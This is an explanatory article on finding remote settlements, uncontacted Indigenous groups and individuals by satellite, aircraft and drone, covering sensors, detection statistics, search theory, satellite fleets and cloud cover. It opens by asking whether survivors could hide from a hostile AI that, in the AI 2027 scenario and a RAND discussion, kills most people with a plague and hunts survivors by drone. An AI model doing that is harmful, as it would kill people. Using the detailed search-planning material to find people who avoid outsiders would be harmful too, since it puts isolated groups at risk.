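# Satellite and aerial detection of remote human settlements and isolated groups

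## How people and settlements are located from above

Satellites, aircraft and drones can show where people live without anyone going there. Health agencies use the images to find villages that vaccinators have missed, and anthropologists use them to monitor Indigenous groups who avoid outsiders. The same methods are relevant to the more speculative question of whether, if most of humanity died, people in remote places would stay hidden from something that looked for them.

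*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) imagines a hostile AI that kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and then sends drones after the few survivors. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer (2025) describes how his team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to kill them all. The team came to think that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about, and saw communities that cut themselves off as the main obstacle to an engineered plague. How much protection remoteness would give depends on what cameras can detect, on tree cover and on how people live, and there is a good deal of evidence about all three.

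### Sensors and the craft that carry them

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, and what they can show depends first on spatial resolution, the width on the ground of one image pixel. Landsat, an American satellite programme, has a resolution of about 30 m for most purposes, while the best commercial satellites reach 30 to 50 cm. Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), in *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, bought 50 cm images of longhouses belonging to uncontacted people (Indigenous groups without sustained contact with outsiders). Each house is about 20 m long, so its roof spans about 40 pixels and its shape is clear. In a 30 m image, the whole building fits inside one pixel, which averages its colour with that of the surrounding soil and trees.

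Optical cameras need daylight and a clear sky, and leaves and branches can hide the ground from them (canopy occlusion). Because clouds can block the view, revisit time matters. This is the interval between two chances for a satellite or fleet to image the same place. One Landsat satellite passes over a given spot every 16 days, and a cloudy pass yields nothing useful. Operators of the sharpest satellites do not photograph the whole Earth at full detail on every orbit, so a customer who wants a picture of a particular place usually has to order it, which is called tasking.

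Thermal sensors record the heat that bodies, fires and surfaces give off. The satellite sensors behind global fire alerts have pixels hundreds of metres wide, so they detect a burning field but usually not a cooking fire. Walker, Flinn and colleagues attributed 116 fire detections to garden burning by the largest known uncontacted group. A thermal camera on a low-flying drone can show a single person lying in an open field at night as a bright spot on cooler ground.

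Synthetic aperture radar sends out its own radio pulses and builds a sharp image from the echoes it gathers along its path. It works at night and through cloud. Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, used land heights measured by a radar on the Space Shuttle and village locations from other sensors. They found that uncontacted villages tend to stand on higher ground than contacted ones.

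Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, some of which reach the ground through gaps in the leaves. Software can remove the echoes from the leaves and map the surface beneath. Archaeologists have used lidar from aircraft to map Maya buildings in the forests of Guatemala. Night-light sensors record light from lamps and streetlights. Walker and Hamilton measured the distance from each village to the nearest light on a map with 3 km cells. Uncontacted villages do not show up as lights on this map, but they were farther from the nearest light than contacted villages were.

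Satellites can cover enormous areas without being noticed by the people below. *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (Walker, Hamilton and Groth, 2014) puts the price of satellite imagery at 50 cm resolution at roughly $10 per square kilometre, compared with $1,500 an hour for a crewed overflight. Overflights show details that satellite images don't, such as the machetes and metal pots in villagers' hands. They also frighten people, who run for cover or shoot arrows at the plane, so observers may well undercount them. Drones fly lower still and can hover, but small battery-powered ones usually have to land within an hour.

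### Direct and indirect signs

Bodies and roofs are direct signs of people, but many of the signs that reveal a remote settlement are indirect, such as garden clearings (patches of forest that people cut, and often burn, for crops), trodden paths, smoke and lamplight. These can be far larger than the people or houses they indicate. At two of the villages that Walker, Hamilton and Groth measured, the houses covered 112 and 128 square metres, while the cleared land covered 3.8 and 3.3 hectares, roughly 300 times as much.

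Coarse images can help locate settlements because clearings are much larger than houses. A half-hectare clearing fills five or six Landsat pixels, even though no house in it fills one. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) compared a yearly forest-loss map made from Landsat data with their own inspection of high-resolution images and found comparable results for isolated groups.

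Clearings are ambiguous, though, because storms, landslides, loggers and drug traffickers also clear forest. Walker, Hamilton and Groth describe more than 30 clearings in one Peruvian national park that looked promising until an overflight found that all were natural. An analyst normally needs a direct sign of settlement, such as a cluster of roofs in a sharper image.

### Four different tasks

Claims that satellites can or cannot find people often run together tasks of very different difficulty.

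Permanent settlements are the easiest to find, and most of the work is now automated. Companies such as Google and Microsoft run a machine-learning model over high-resolution images. The model labels each pixel as building or not building, and a further step turns each cluster of building pixels into an outline, called a building footprint. Other producers publish a settlement layer instead, a gridded map that marks cells as built-up or gives the built-up share of each cell. These products are good enough for much practical work, but they differ from one another. Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues (2024), in *Building footprint data for countries in Africa*, compared the main footprint collections for the continent, found clear differences in the number and total area of buildings, and warned users against treating the products as interchangeable. Where two collections disagree about the same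 ground at the same date, at least one has missed buildings or marked some that do not exist. Collections may also differ because their images are of different ages, and one used images from as early as 2005.

The next task is to confirm that people still live in a settlement, since buildings can remain standing after they leave. In *Finding inhabited settlements and tracking vaccination progress*, Higgins, Adamu and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in Borno State, Nigeria, where the Boko Haram insurgency had closed much of the countryside to polio vaccinators. They used vegetation to tell whether settlements were inhabited. Grass grows thickly there after the summer rains, but daily use keeps paths and courtyards bare, so a village with overgrown courtyards has probably been abandoned. They judged 3,203 of 11,927 settlements abandoned, including 1,311 that still had at least some buildings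 standing and would have appeared inhabited on a map based only on roofs.

Abandonment shows up in overhead images only after a delay. If a family leaves in the dry season, nothing grows over its yard until the next rains, so the village still looks occupied for months.

Following a group that moves is harder still. In late 2014 a group of uncontacted Yanomami in northern Brazil left its village, and for a year and a half nobody outside knew where its people were, or whether gold miners had killed them. Walker and Hamilton searched Landsat data, but a satellite fire alert eventually pointed to the new site. They then tasked a satellite to photograph it, and the image, from May 2016, showed a new communal house and large gardens. The Brazilian authorities and a Yanomami association organised a flight to confirm the find. This success depended on the group settling down again and burning forest.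 Walker, Flinn and colleagues report no fire detections for most other uncontacted groups, and neither the forest-loss record nor the fire record shows any sign of one small farming village in Peru for five years. They call the Mashco Piro, nomadic hunter-gatherers of the same region, nearly impossible to track by satellite. Outsiders have learned about the Mashco Piro mostly from chance encounters and from temporary huts on riverbanks.

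Success in mapping villages carries over very little to finding one person. Seen from directly above, someone standing up fills less than one 50 cm pixel and someone lying down fills three or four, too few to distinguish a person from a rock or a stump. Searchers therefore use aircraft and drones, which bring the camera closer but cover less ground. They measure their work by probability of detection, the chance that a search finds a target that is in the searched area, which can be calculated with formulas from search theory. A person also moves during the search and may be under trees throughout.

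### Recall, precision and the households that maps miss

Recall and precision measure how well a search or map has done. Recall is the share of real objects that it finds, and precision is the share of reported objects that are real. The Borno work is a useful example because security personnel visited 1,631 of the settlements and recorded whether anyone was there.

| Reading of the images | Visitors found people | Visitors found nobody |
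|---|---|---|
| Inhabited, wholly or partly | 1,064 | 186 |
| Abandoned | 70 | 311 |

Visitors found people in 1,134 settlements, and the analysts had marked 1,064 of these as inhabited, so recall was 93.8%. The analysts had marked 1,250 settlements as inhabited in all, so precision was 85.1%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.89. Visitors found nobody in the other 186 settlements marked as inhabited, but some of these may have emptied too recently for grass to show it, or may have been places where people ran from armed visitors, so the true precision could be higher.

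A more serious limit is that all 1,631 settlements came from a list the vaccination programme had already compiled. The 93.8% is therefore the share of already known inhabited places that analysts recognised, and it does not account for hamlets missing from the list.

Walker and Hamilton's search for unknown villages shows how much testing a model on known villages can overstate its ability to find new ones. They trained a model on 500 contacted and 25 uncontacted villages, then tested it by withholding one village at a time and asking the model to classify it. It recognised all 25 uncontacted villages, a recall of 100%. They then ran it on the land around known groups, which produced 20 candidate clearings, and obtained sharp images of eight. Three contained villages, two of which had been abandoned years before, and the other five were natural. Precision was 3/8, or 37.5%. The model had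 been trained only to distinguish contacted from uncontacted villages, so it had no practice at separating villages from natural clearings such as landslides. They had also excluded every clearing under half a hectare to remove natural gaps, a sensible filter that would also exclude very small settlements.

Recall could not be calculated in the new area. Anyone can check precision by looking at the things marked on a map, but recall requires an independent count of what is there, and no such count exists for the most isolated people.

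A map can be good for planning and still miss the most isolated people. Suppose a district has 1,000 houses, 960 in villages and 40 alone in the forest, and a map shows 950 of the village houses and 8 of the forest houses. Its overall recall is 95.8%, which would satisfy most people ordering vaccines or siting a clinic, but its recall for the forest houses is only 20%. Producers' choices can widen this gap. Google's building footprint collection leaves out detections with a confidence score below 0.60, which removes many false buildings, but a small thatched roof half covered by branches is also likely to score low.

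Global population maps appear to undercount rural people. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested five global grids, which spread census totals over small cells, mostly with the help of satellite data. They compared the grids with the number of people that authorities reported moving out of 307 reservoir sites in 35 countries. All five undercounted, by between 53% and 84%, though by 2010, the last year compared, the best grid's shortfall had fallen to about 32%. They attribute the shortfall mainly to incomplete censuses, and also to tree cover and coarse imagery, so failure to detect houses from above explains only part of it. But the grid with the largest error, the European Commission's GHS-POP, places people only where its satellite-derived map shows buildings, and an earlier test found that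 this map picked up about 4% of rural buildings. Other researchers found no systematic undercount in GHS-POP for cities.

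## What search theory predicts

A planner can estimate how well a satellite or aerial search will do before it begins. The arithmetic is simple and most of it is decades old, but the numbers it requires are hard to get for people who live under trees.

### Pixels on target

The simplest calculation divides the target's width by the pixel's width. A hut 6 m wide spans 12 pixels in an image with 0.5 m resolution, two pixels at 3 m and about half a pixel at 10 m. A standing person, about half a metre across the shoulders, spans about one pixel at 0.5 m.

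The best-known rules for how many pixels are needed to detect or identify an object go back to 1958, when John Johnson, an American night-vision researcher, tested how finely observers had to resolve a military target. He measured detail in cycles, each a dark bar beside a light bar that an observer can just tell apart. According to *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), observers had an even chance of detecting a target with about 1 cycle across it, recognising its class (such as jeep or tank) with 4, and identifying its exact type with 6.4. A digital image needs at least two pixels per cycle, so the thresholds are roughly 2, 8 and 13 pixels across the target.

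In 1974 Johnson and a colleague published a formula for the probability of success at any number of cycles across the target. If N is that number, N50 the number that gives an even chance, and x = N ÷ N50, then the probability with unlimited viewing time is x^E ÷ (1 + x^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7x. The table applies the formula to the 6 m hut, but the results are illustrative because the formula describes people looking for military vehicles.

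| Resolution | Pixels across the hut | Chance of detection | Chance of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12 | over 99% | 82% |
| 1 m | 6 | over 99% | 28% |
| 3 m | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 m | 0.6 | 3% | under 0.1% |

For a person who spans one pixel at 0.5 m resolution, the same formula gives an 11% chance of detection and less than a 1% chance of recognition.

Targets are much harder to detect against a cluttered background. In a 1983 experiment that Sjaardema and colleagues describe, observers needed 0.5 cycles for an even chance of detection in a plain scene, but 2.5 in a cluttered one. With the 2.5-cycle figure, the chance of detecting the hut at 3 m drops from 50% to 6%, but at 0.5 m it is still 98%.

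Software now does most of this looking, and its limits are similar. In *You Only Look Twice*, Van Etten (2018) trained separate neural networks to find cars in aerial photographs at thirteen resolutions, then tested them on photographs from Utah, which was left out of the training. The F1 score was 0.92 when a car was 20 pixels long, 0.87 at 5 pixels and 0.27 at 1 pixel. Cars are an easy case because they look much alike and mostly sit on plain tarmac. Finer distinctions take more pixels. In *From Pixels to Planes*, Ciolino and Maddox (2024) used a network that also had to tell 120 kinds of aircraft apart. They put the coarsest usable resolution at 0.86 m for aircraft with wingspans under 20 m, or up to 23 pixels.

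Targets smaller than a pixel can still show up, because a bright roof can change the colour of the pixel that contains it. In *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026), a network detected small rural buildings in 10 m images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, though their outlines were often shifted or too large. Results at that resolution vary a lot with the target. *Towards Large Scale Geostatistical Methane Monitoring with Part-based Object Detection* (2025) also tried 10 m images, but its network missed many objects entirely. Cultivated land is easier to detect, but *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), a comparison of satellite images of Ukrainian farmland, found that detection of small fields dropped most sharply at 10 m.

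People are at the limit of what the sharpest commercial satellites can show. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Detection Using Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, marked more than 120,000 people by hand in 0.3 m images of Chinese squares, beaches, snowfields and deserts. Each person appeared as a blurred dot about three pixels wide. The network they trained on these images found 60% of the people in a test set, and 73% of the dots it reported were people. Most of these people were in the open in places that draw crowds, so the result is close to a best case.

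### Sweep width and random search

A drone or aircraft can search only a strip of ground at a time. The mathematics of covering an area in strips comes from the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and especially from the mathematician B. O. Koopman. Richardson's *Search Theory* dates many of the basic concepts to the spring of 1942.

The central quantity in search theory is sweep width. A target close to the searcher's track is easier to notice than one far to the side, and the sweep width, W, is the area under the curve of detection probability against sideways distance from the track. A sensor that detects everything within 25 m on either side and nothing beyond has a sweep width of 50 m. So does a sensor that detects half of everything within 50 m on either side and nothing beyond. On average, both find the same number of scattered targets per kilometre of track.

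Multiplying W by the length of the track, L, and dividing by the area, A, gives the coverage, C. Koopman's formula for a search along a random track is then:

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C), where C = W × L ÷ A

The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) divides the track into n short pieces. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so it has a WL/(nA) chance of passing over the target and a 1 − WL/(nA) chance of missing it. If the pieces are placed independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(nA))^n, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows.

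The derivation assumes that the target stays still and is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that the pieces of track are independent, and that the sensor detects everything within W/2 of the track and nothing farther away. The last assumption matters little, because the result depends on the sensor only through W and holds for almost any realistic sensor.

Suppose a drone with a sweep width of 50 m flies 100 km over an area of 10 km². It sweeps 5 km², so the coverage C is 0.5 and the probability of detection is 39%. The probability is below 50% because a random track crosses itself. Three such searches raise C to 1.5 and the probability to 78%. Returns keep shrinking, and reaching 99% would take about 920 km of flying. Over a forest of 1 million km², the drone would have to fly 20 million km, or about 500 times round the equator, to reach a coverage of 1, which gives a 63% chance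 of finding any particular target.

Searchers who fly evenly spaced parallel lines can find more than those who search at random. At a coverage of 1, a perfect sensor on perfect lines finds everything, and the standard model of a human lookout predicts 79% detection. The U.S. Coast Guard nevertheless argues for the random formula as the most realistic estimate in real operations. Navigation errors, tired observers and poor visibility all make the actual coverage less even than planned, and parallel lines lose their advantage once the error in the searcher's position relative to the target is as large as the sweep width.

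Flying a drone higher lets its camera cover more ground but shows each person in less detail. For example, when each pixel covers 2 cm of ground, a camera 4,000 pixels wide covers a strip 80 m wide, and a person's shoulders span 25 pixels. At a height where each pixel covers 10 cm, the strip is 400 m wide but the shoulders span only 5 pixels. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) uses Johnson's thresholds to calculate the height at which a rescue drone has the best chance of finding someone at sea.

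All of this assumes that the target is in the search area. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the 78% search above has a 39% chance of success. Planners therefore put most effort where they think the target is most likely to be, and their estimate of success is only as good as that guess. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) includes a proof that, for a target that stays still, the true detection probability of an optimal plan approaches 1 as search time goes to infinity, but the result does not give a time by which the target will be found.

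### Repeated looks through gaps

In a forest, a sensor may pass directly over a hut and record only leaves. Suppose each view has an independent chance g of seeing the ground at a given spot. The chance that at least one of n views succeeds is then 1 − (1 − g)^n. With an illustrative g of 0.1, ten views give a 65% chance and thirty give 96%. Xiao and colleagues note that cloud can stretch a five-day revisit time to 10 or 15 days, so thirty clear views from one satellite might take about a year. Under these assumptions, a patient searcher would eventually see the ground in most forests.

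Real views are correlated, though, because trees stay where they are and many satellites pass at the same time of day, often at similar angles. A spot that an evergreen crown covers in March is probably still covered in April. Suppose the average chance of seeing a spot in one view is still 0.1, but half the spots have a chance of 0.2 in every view and the other half lie under crowns that never open. The chance of seeing a spot at least once is then 45% after ten views and 50% after thirty, and further views cannot raise it above 50%. The limit is the share of spots that are ever visible from the sensor's viewing directions. A view from a new angle, or after the leaves have fallen, can add more than many repeats of the old one.

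A person visible through a gap may also go unrecognised. If software picks out 60% of the people in clear view, as in the Chinese crowd images, the chance of detection per view falls from 0.1 to 0.06. The chance of detecting the person at least once is then 46% after ten independent views and 84% after thirty.

The calculation applies to things under the canopy. A garden clearing makes its own gap, usually a large one, so people who farm in a forest are much more exposed than one would estimate from the value of g for the surrounding trees.

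Movement causes a different problem for the formulas. Aimless wandering may have little effect. *A mathematical model for calculating non detection probability*, a thesis, simulated a wandering target and a fixed sensor, and its results approached the general form of Koopman's formula when the target travelled a long way between turns. Movement affects organised sweeps more, because their advantage comes from never covering the same ground twice, and a target can cross from a strip the searchers haven't reached into one they have already searched. The U.S. Coast Guard warns that a pattern designed for a still object can cover the wrong area relative to a drifting one.

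The formula fails when the target reacts to the search, because the target's visibility then depends on the search itself. Suppose people hear the drone in the example above and take cover on four passes out of five. The effective sweep width falls from 50 m to 10 m, and the probability of detection falls from 39% to 10%. Lost hikers, by contrast, try to be seen, and the U.S. Coast Guard lists flares, smoke and lights among the things that affect sweep width. A detection rate from rescue work may therefore be much too high for people who don't want to be found. Satellites largely avoid this problem because people on the ground don't notice them.

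### Rare targets and false alarms

The formulas so far cover only misses. Over a large area, false alarms can be the bigger problem, because almost every place searched is empty.

The Earth has about 149 million km² of land. Suppose that, in a grid of 1 km² tiles covering this land, 10,000 tiles contain inhabited places that no map shows, leaving aside tiles with known settlements. A detector with 95% recall would flag 9,500 of those tiles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would also flag about 149,000 empty tiles, so its precision would be 9,500 ÷ 158,490, or about 6%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be respectable in many tests, precision would be 0.6%.

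A search's precision depends as much on how common the target is as on how good the detector is. Walker and Hamilton's precision of 37.5% came from land around groups that were already known, where a village was much more likely than on an average tile. The same method would probably be much less precise across a whole continent.

The remedy is to examine only the flagged tiles again, in more detail. Suppose this second check also has 95% recall and wrongly confirms 1% of the empty tiles it examines.

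| Stage | Inhabited tiles remaining | Empty tiles remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 10,000 | 148,990,000 | 0.007% |
| After the coarse pass | 9,500 | 148,990 | 6% |
| After the sharper look | 9,025 | 1,490 | 86% |

The second look needs sharp images of only about 0.1% of the land. At the $10 per square kilometre that Walker, Hamilton and Groth quoted in 2014, those images would cost about $1.6 million, compared with $1.5 billion for the whole land surface. Computing is a minor constraint. In 2018, Van Etten's software processed about 30 km² a minute on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 processors would cover all the land in about five weeks, or perhaps ten including the steps before and after detection.

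Developers build the same division of labour into software. *Object Detection in Satellite Imagery using 2-Step Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes two networks for finding golf courses, one tuned for recall and the other for precision.

The sharper pass cannot recover the 500 inhabited tiles that the coarse pass missed, and it misses another 475. A planner with more money can make the coarse pass less strict and buy more sharp images. The table treats the errors of the two passes as independent, but a landslide scar that resembles a garden at 10 m may still resemble one at 0.5 m, so the second pass may remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

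Looking again at a different time can help where sharper images don't. While labeling people for their data set, Xiao and colleagues compared images from different dates and ruled out dots that hadn't moved, such as street lamps and stone pillars. The International Ice Patrol, which tracks icebergs in the North Atlantic, has used overlapping passes by radar aircraft in a similar way. Operators calculated each object's course and speed to identify and discard ships.

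False alarms are a particular problem for small targets. According to *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026), false positives in global building maps are disproportionately small footprints. In the crowd images that contained only one to five people, precision fell from 73% to 36%. Precision in a real search may be lower still, because the researchers had removed every empty image. Each image covered a square about 77 m wide. If the network produced one false detection per 100 empty images, an assumed but plausible rate, it would produce 1.7 per square kilometre, or 1.7 million in a forest the size of Egypt.

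### Numbers that need fieldwork

Sweep width has to come from experiments, because it combines the effects of the sensor, target, terrain and weather in one number. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) reports five such experiments in different American landscapes. The researchers placed dummy search objects at random points along a marked course, sent volunteer searchers through on foot, and calculated the sweep width from what they found and missed. It was 142 m for an adult in conspicuous clothing in a Virginia forest in winter, and 17 m for an adult in inconspicuous clothing in dense forest in Washington State. In the illustrative search above, with 100 km of track over 10 km², these widths give detection probabilities of 76% and 16%, so a planner who guessed the sweep width could misjudge the probability by that much.

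These figures are for people on foot and don't carry over to aircraft. The U.S. Coast Guard's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* advises anyone planning a trial from the air to consult the designers first, because the method would need extensive changes. In 1996, the U.S. Coast Guard wrote that nobody had ever confirmed the standard model of a human lookout for any situation, although rescue planners had used it for about 50 years. *Speed, slope, and synchrony* (Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners of land searches still rely on rules of thumb, few of which researchers have tested against field data.

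The result is just as sensitive to the gap rate. If g is 0.05 instead of 0.1, ten independent views give 40% instead of 65%. Repeated views cannot find places that stay hidden every time, so the average gap rate is not enough to determine the limit on what they can find. To measure how many places stay hidden, experimenters would have to put people or objects at known positions under real trees, image them many times from several directions, and count the ones that never appear.

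## What the commercial satellite fleet can watch

Search formulas assume that images are available. In practice, a handful of public and commercial fleets supply them, and the operators publish enough figures to estimate how often, and at what resolution, these fleets could photograph all the world's land.

### The fleets in late 2026

Sentinel-2 is the main free source of images at 10 m resolution. The European Space Agency (ESA) has launched three Sentinel-2 satellites, in 2015, 2017 and 2024. Each images a swath (strip of ground) 290 km wide, and a pair of them revisits each point on the equator every five days (ESA 2015). The oldest is past its minimum life of seven years. As of March 2026, its extended campaign was due to end in May 2026, with an extension to the end of 2027 under consideration (Albani 2026, *ESA Agency report*).

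Planet, an American company, covers far more ground each day. It has more than 200 small satellites called Doves, according to The Next Web, with a resolution of 3.7 m. Planet resamples their images to 3 m pixels and says the Doves can capture up to 300 million km² a day, about twice the Earth's land area. It advertises a daily image of the entire landmass, though its technical documentation describes the coverage as "near-daily". For more detail, it has about 15 SkySats and the newer Pelicans, both of which supply 0.5 m images. Exterra JSC's *Three AI-Enabled High-Resolution Imaging Satellites Expand Sovereign Intelligence Network* reports five Pelican launches in 2025 and three more in the first batch of 2026.

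Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells the sharpest images in large quantities. It has ten satellites and advertises up to 15 revisits a day and more than 3.5 million km² of daily coverage at 30 cm resolution. Vantor (2024) gave a daily total of nearly 7 million km² including its less sharp satellites.

BlackSky, a smaller American company, advertises "hourly revisit" and 35 cm images in its *Gen-3*, but its promise to deliver within 60 minutes is based on having 16 satellites in orbit. In March 2026 BlackSky wrote of "daily Gen-3 and hourly Gen-2 monitoring", so the hourly rate then applied to its older, less sharp satellites.

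ICEYE, a Finnish company, builds synthetic aperture radar satellites. It had launched 76 by 7 July (ICEYE, 2026), and ESA puts the number at 82 for 2026. The newest in orbit reach 16 cm resolution. Commercial customers can use fewer satellites than these totals, because some belong to governments.

| Fleet | Sharpest images | Advertised revisit time | Area per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | about 30 million km² (land area ÷ 5) |
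| Planet's Doves | 3 to 4 m | about 1 day | up to 300 million km² |
| Planet's SkySats and Pelicans | 0.5 m | under a day | chosen scenes only |
| Vantor | 30 cm | up to 15 visits a day | 3.5 million km² at 30 cm, nearly 7 million in all |
| BlackSky | 35 cm | 1 hour to 1 day | chosen scenes only |
| ICEYE (radar) | 16 cm | 20 hours on average at the equator | chosen scenes only |

Commercial operators plan to launch more satellites. Planet announced plans for Pelicans with 30 cm resolution, starting later in 2026, and Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding* reports that the company wants to field Owl, its fleet for monitoring broad areas, sooner. Vantor plans a 40 cm fleet called Pulse for 2027 and a 20 cm fleet called Vantage for 2029. In September 2026, SatNews' *EnduroSat Secures $205 Million Funding Round and Wins 24-Bus Contract for Vantor* reported an order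 for 24 satellite bodies. ICEYE aims to build 100 satellites a year by 2027, up from 50, and its next model will have 11 cm resolution, according to *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026).

### Why sharp images cover little ground

An imaging satellite records the ground as lines of pixels, so the width of its swath is the number of pixels in a line times the width of each pixel. Sentinel-2 has a 290 km swath and 10 m pixels, which works out to 29,000 pixels per line. Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists WorldView-1, one of Vantor's older satellites, with a resolution of 0.5 m and a swath of 17.7 km, or 35,400 pixels per line. The two satellites record a similar number of pixels per line, but WorldView-1's pixels are 20 times narrower, so its swath is about 16 times narrower.

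The width of the strip a satellite images largely determines how long a full survey takes. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about 15 times a day and crosses the equator in daylight once per orbit. The equator is about 40,000 km long, so strips 290 km wide need about 138 crossings, or nine days. Sentinel-2's strips are this wide but overlap, so one satellite takes ten days and a pair takes five. Strips 17.7 km wide need about 2,260 crossings, or five months. Planet shortens the survey by flying a couple of hundred satellites at once, but their images have a resolution of only 3 to 4 m.

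High-resolution satellites can turn to look sideways, so they can image a chosen place on many more orbits than those that pass directly over it. Advertised revisit times depend on this. ICEYE's newest radars can aim anywhere within a band 400 km wide, but each image covers only a small part of it. According to ESA, one ICEYE satellite can capture a scene 5 km across at 1 m resolution, a strip 30 km across at 3 m, or a scan 100 km across at a resolution of up to 15 m. Covering all of Earth's land with 5 km scenes would take about 6 million images, or 20 months at 10,000 a day.

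A fleet can image everything coarsely or a few places sharply. Sharp imaging therefore depends on tasking, in which someone chooses the places to image. According to Spatial Source's *Vantor plans new 20cm, 40cm satellite fleets*, Vantor says its planned system will resolve the trade-off between resolution and revisit frequency. Two specialised fleets would ease the trade-off for the customer, but each satellite would still be subject to it.

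### Pixels, days and dollars

Imaging the Earth's 149 million km² of land once takes about 1.5 × 10^12 pixels at 10 m resolution, 1.7 × 10^13 at 3 m and 6 × 10^14 at 0.5 m. At full capacity, Planet's Doves collect about 3.3 × 10^13 pixels a day and Vantor's 30 cm satellites about 3.9 × 10^13, counting one colour band for each. Although these totals are similar, Planet's pixels cover about 86 times as much ground.

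Vantor would need 43 days to cover all land once at 30 cm, or 21 days if it used all its satellites and accepted some 0.5 m images. Both figures assume cloudless skies and no other customers. With a capacity of nearly 7 million km² a day, it could make 15 daily visits to only about 470,000 km², an area the size of Papua New Guinea and 0.3% of the land.

Analyzing the images costs far less than buying them. At the speed of Van Etten's software, one graphics processor would take about 83,000 hours to search all land once. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is roughly $170,000, or twice as much with the steps before and after detection. The images would cost about $1.5 billion at 2014 prices. About 80 such processors could process everything Vantor collects at 30 cm as it arrives. Storage is manageable too, since one pass at 0.5 m comes to about 820 terabytes before compression,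 at the 11 bits per pixel that WorldView-1 records.

Machine-learning models already search imagery of the whole world, though mostly at coarser resolution. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the resulting maps. The Global Building Atlas outlines 2.75 billion buildings, mostly from Planet's 2019 images, and adds outlines from other collections. Microsoft's TEMPO estimates building density in cells 77 m wide for every quarter from early 2018 to mid-2025, 30 global maps in all. If its source images have pixels of about 4 m, TEMPO's model has processed about 3 × 10^14 pixels, half as many as one pass over all land at 0.5 m would require. Its developers acknowledge that it can miss small or isolated structures.

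Existing satellites could also handle the two-stage search, in which a coarse pass picks the places for a sharper look. The worked example earlier flagged about 158,000 tiles of 1 km² each, which together cover less than 5% of the area Vantor collects in a day at 30 cm. The flagged tiles would be scattered, however, and a satellite has to turn to each one. If every tile used up a 100 km² scene, the second look would take four or five days, plus any wait for clouds to clear.

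Automated screening can miss small targets, as gold mining in Brazil's Yanomami Indigenous Territory illustrates. MAAP's *Illegal gold mining in Yanomami Indigenous Territory (northern Brazilian Amazon)* (2026) describes how analysts at Instituto Socioambiental, a Brazilian organisation, check Planet and Sentinel-2 images by eye every month, using the known positions of villages, gardens and airstrips to tell mines from other clearings. In 2025 they found 121 new patches of mining covering 45 hectares in all, 90% of them smaller than one hectare. Amazon Mining Watch, which runs a machine-learning model on Sentinel-2 images, found no new mining that year, though its 2024 total of 80 hectares had been close to the analysts' 84. The new patches averaged 0.37 hectares, less than many garden clearings, and may have been too small for the model. The analysts may also have missed some mines, since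 nobody has an independent count.

### Cloud and darkness

Optical satellites get a clear view on only a minority of passes. Zhou, Neigh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards seamless global 30-meter terrestrial monitoring*, combined images from two Landsat and two Sentinel-2 satellites for 2022. On average, a satellite passed over a given place every 1.6 days, or about 228 times a year, and 69 of those passes (30%) gave a clear view. The tropics had the fewest clear views. If only 30% of passes were clear, Vantor's 43-day survey would take more than four months, though operators can shorten this by using weather forecasts to choose where to point their satellites.

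The most detailed figures for the tropics come from Flores-Anderson, Cardille and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial and Temporal Availability of Cloud-free Optical Observations in the Tropics*. They counted the clear views that Landsat and Sentinel-2 obtained of each 30 m square across 59.4 million km² from 2017 to 2021. In 2021 the median was 49 views per square and the lower quartile was 32. They also checked 300 random places by eye and found that the automated count was about 6% too low.

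Forty-nine clear views a year is nearly one a week, but they cluster in the drier months. In the areas of Asia where forest is disappearing fastest, the average longest wait for a clear view was about 100 days, and in Oceania it was about 120. For the equivalent areas of Africa, the researchers' summary, *Where and when there are satellite data gaps due to cloud coverage*, reports that by November the average place has waited about 100 days. In South America, clear views are most likely in October and November and least likely from March to May. The formula for repeated looks treats views as independent, so it overestimates the chance of detection in a search that must finish within one wet season.

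Additional satellites greatly increase the number of clear views. Over tropical forests, the median rose from about 12 a year in 2017 and 2018 to about 40 a year from 2019 to 2021, when Sentinel-2 data became more plentiful. In 2017, about 2 million km² of tropical forest, roughly the area of Mexico, had no clear views.

Clouds leave gaps even in daily satellite imagery. *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping with Planet NICFI* (2025) used 56 mosaics of the Amazon that Planet had assembled from its frequent images, most of them covering a month each. On average, a location was clear in only 32 of the 56. Parts of the southern Amazon were clear in nearly all of them, while one tile in French Guiana averaged 0.25 clear mosaics. About 8% of the tiles contained pixels that never passed the researchers' initial filter for cloud and shade, which they later relaxed for the worst regions. *From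 Forest to Future Capital* (2026) used Planet's images to follow the construction of Indonesia's new capital in Borneo from 2021 to 2026. A single cloud-free image covered the whole government district only in 2023 and 2024, so the researchers combined images from several dates for each of the other years.

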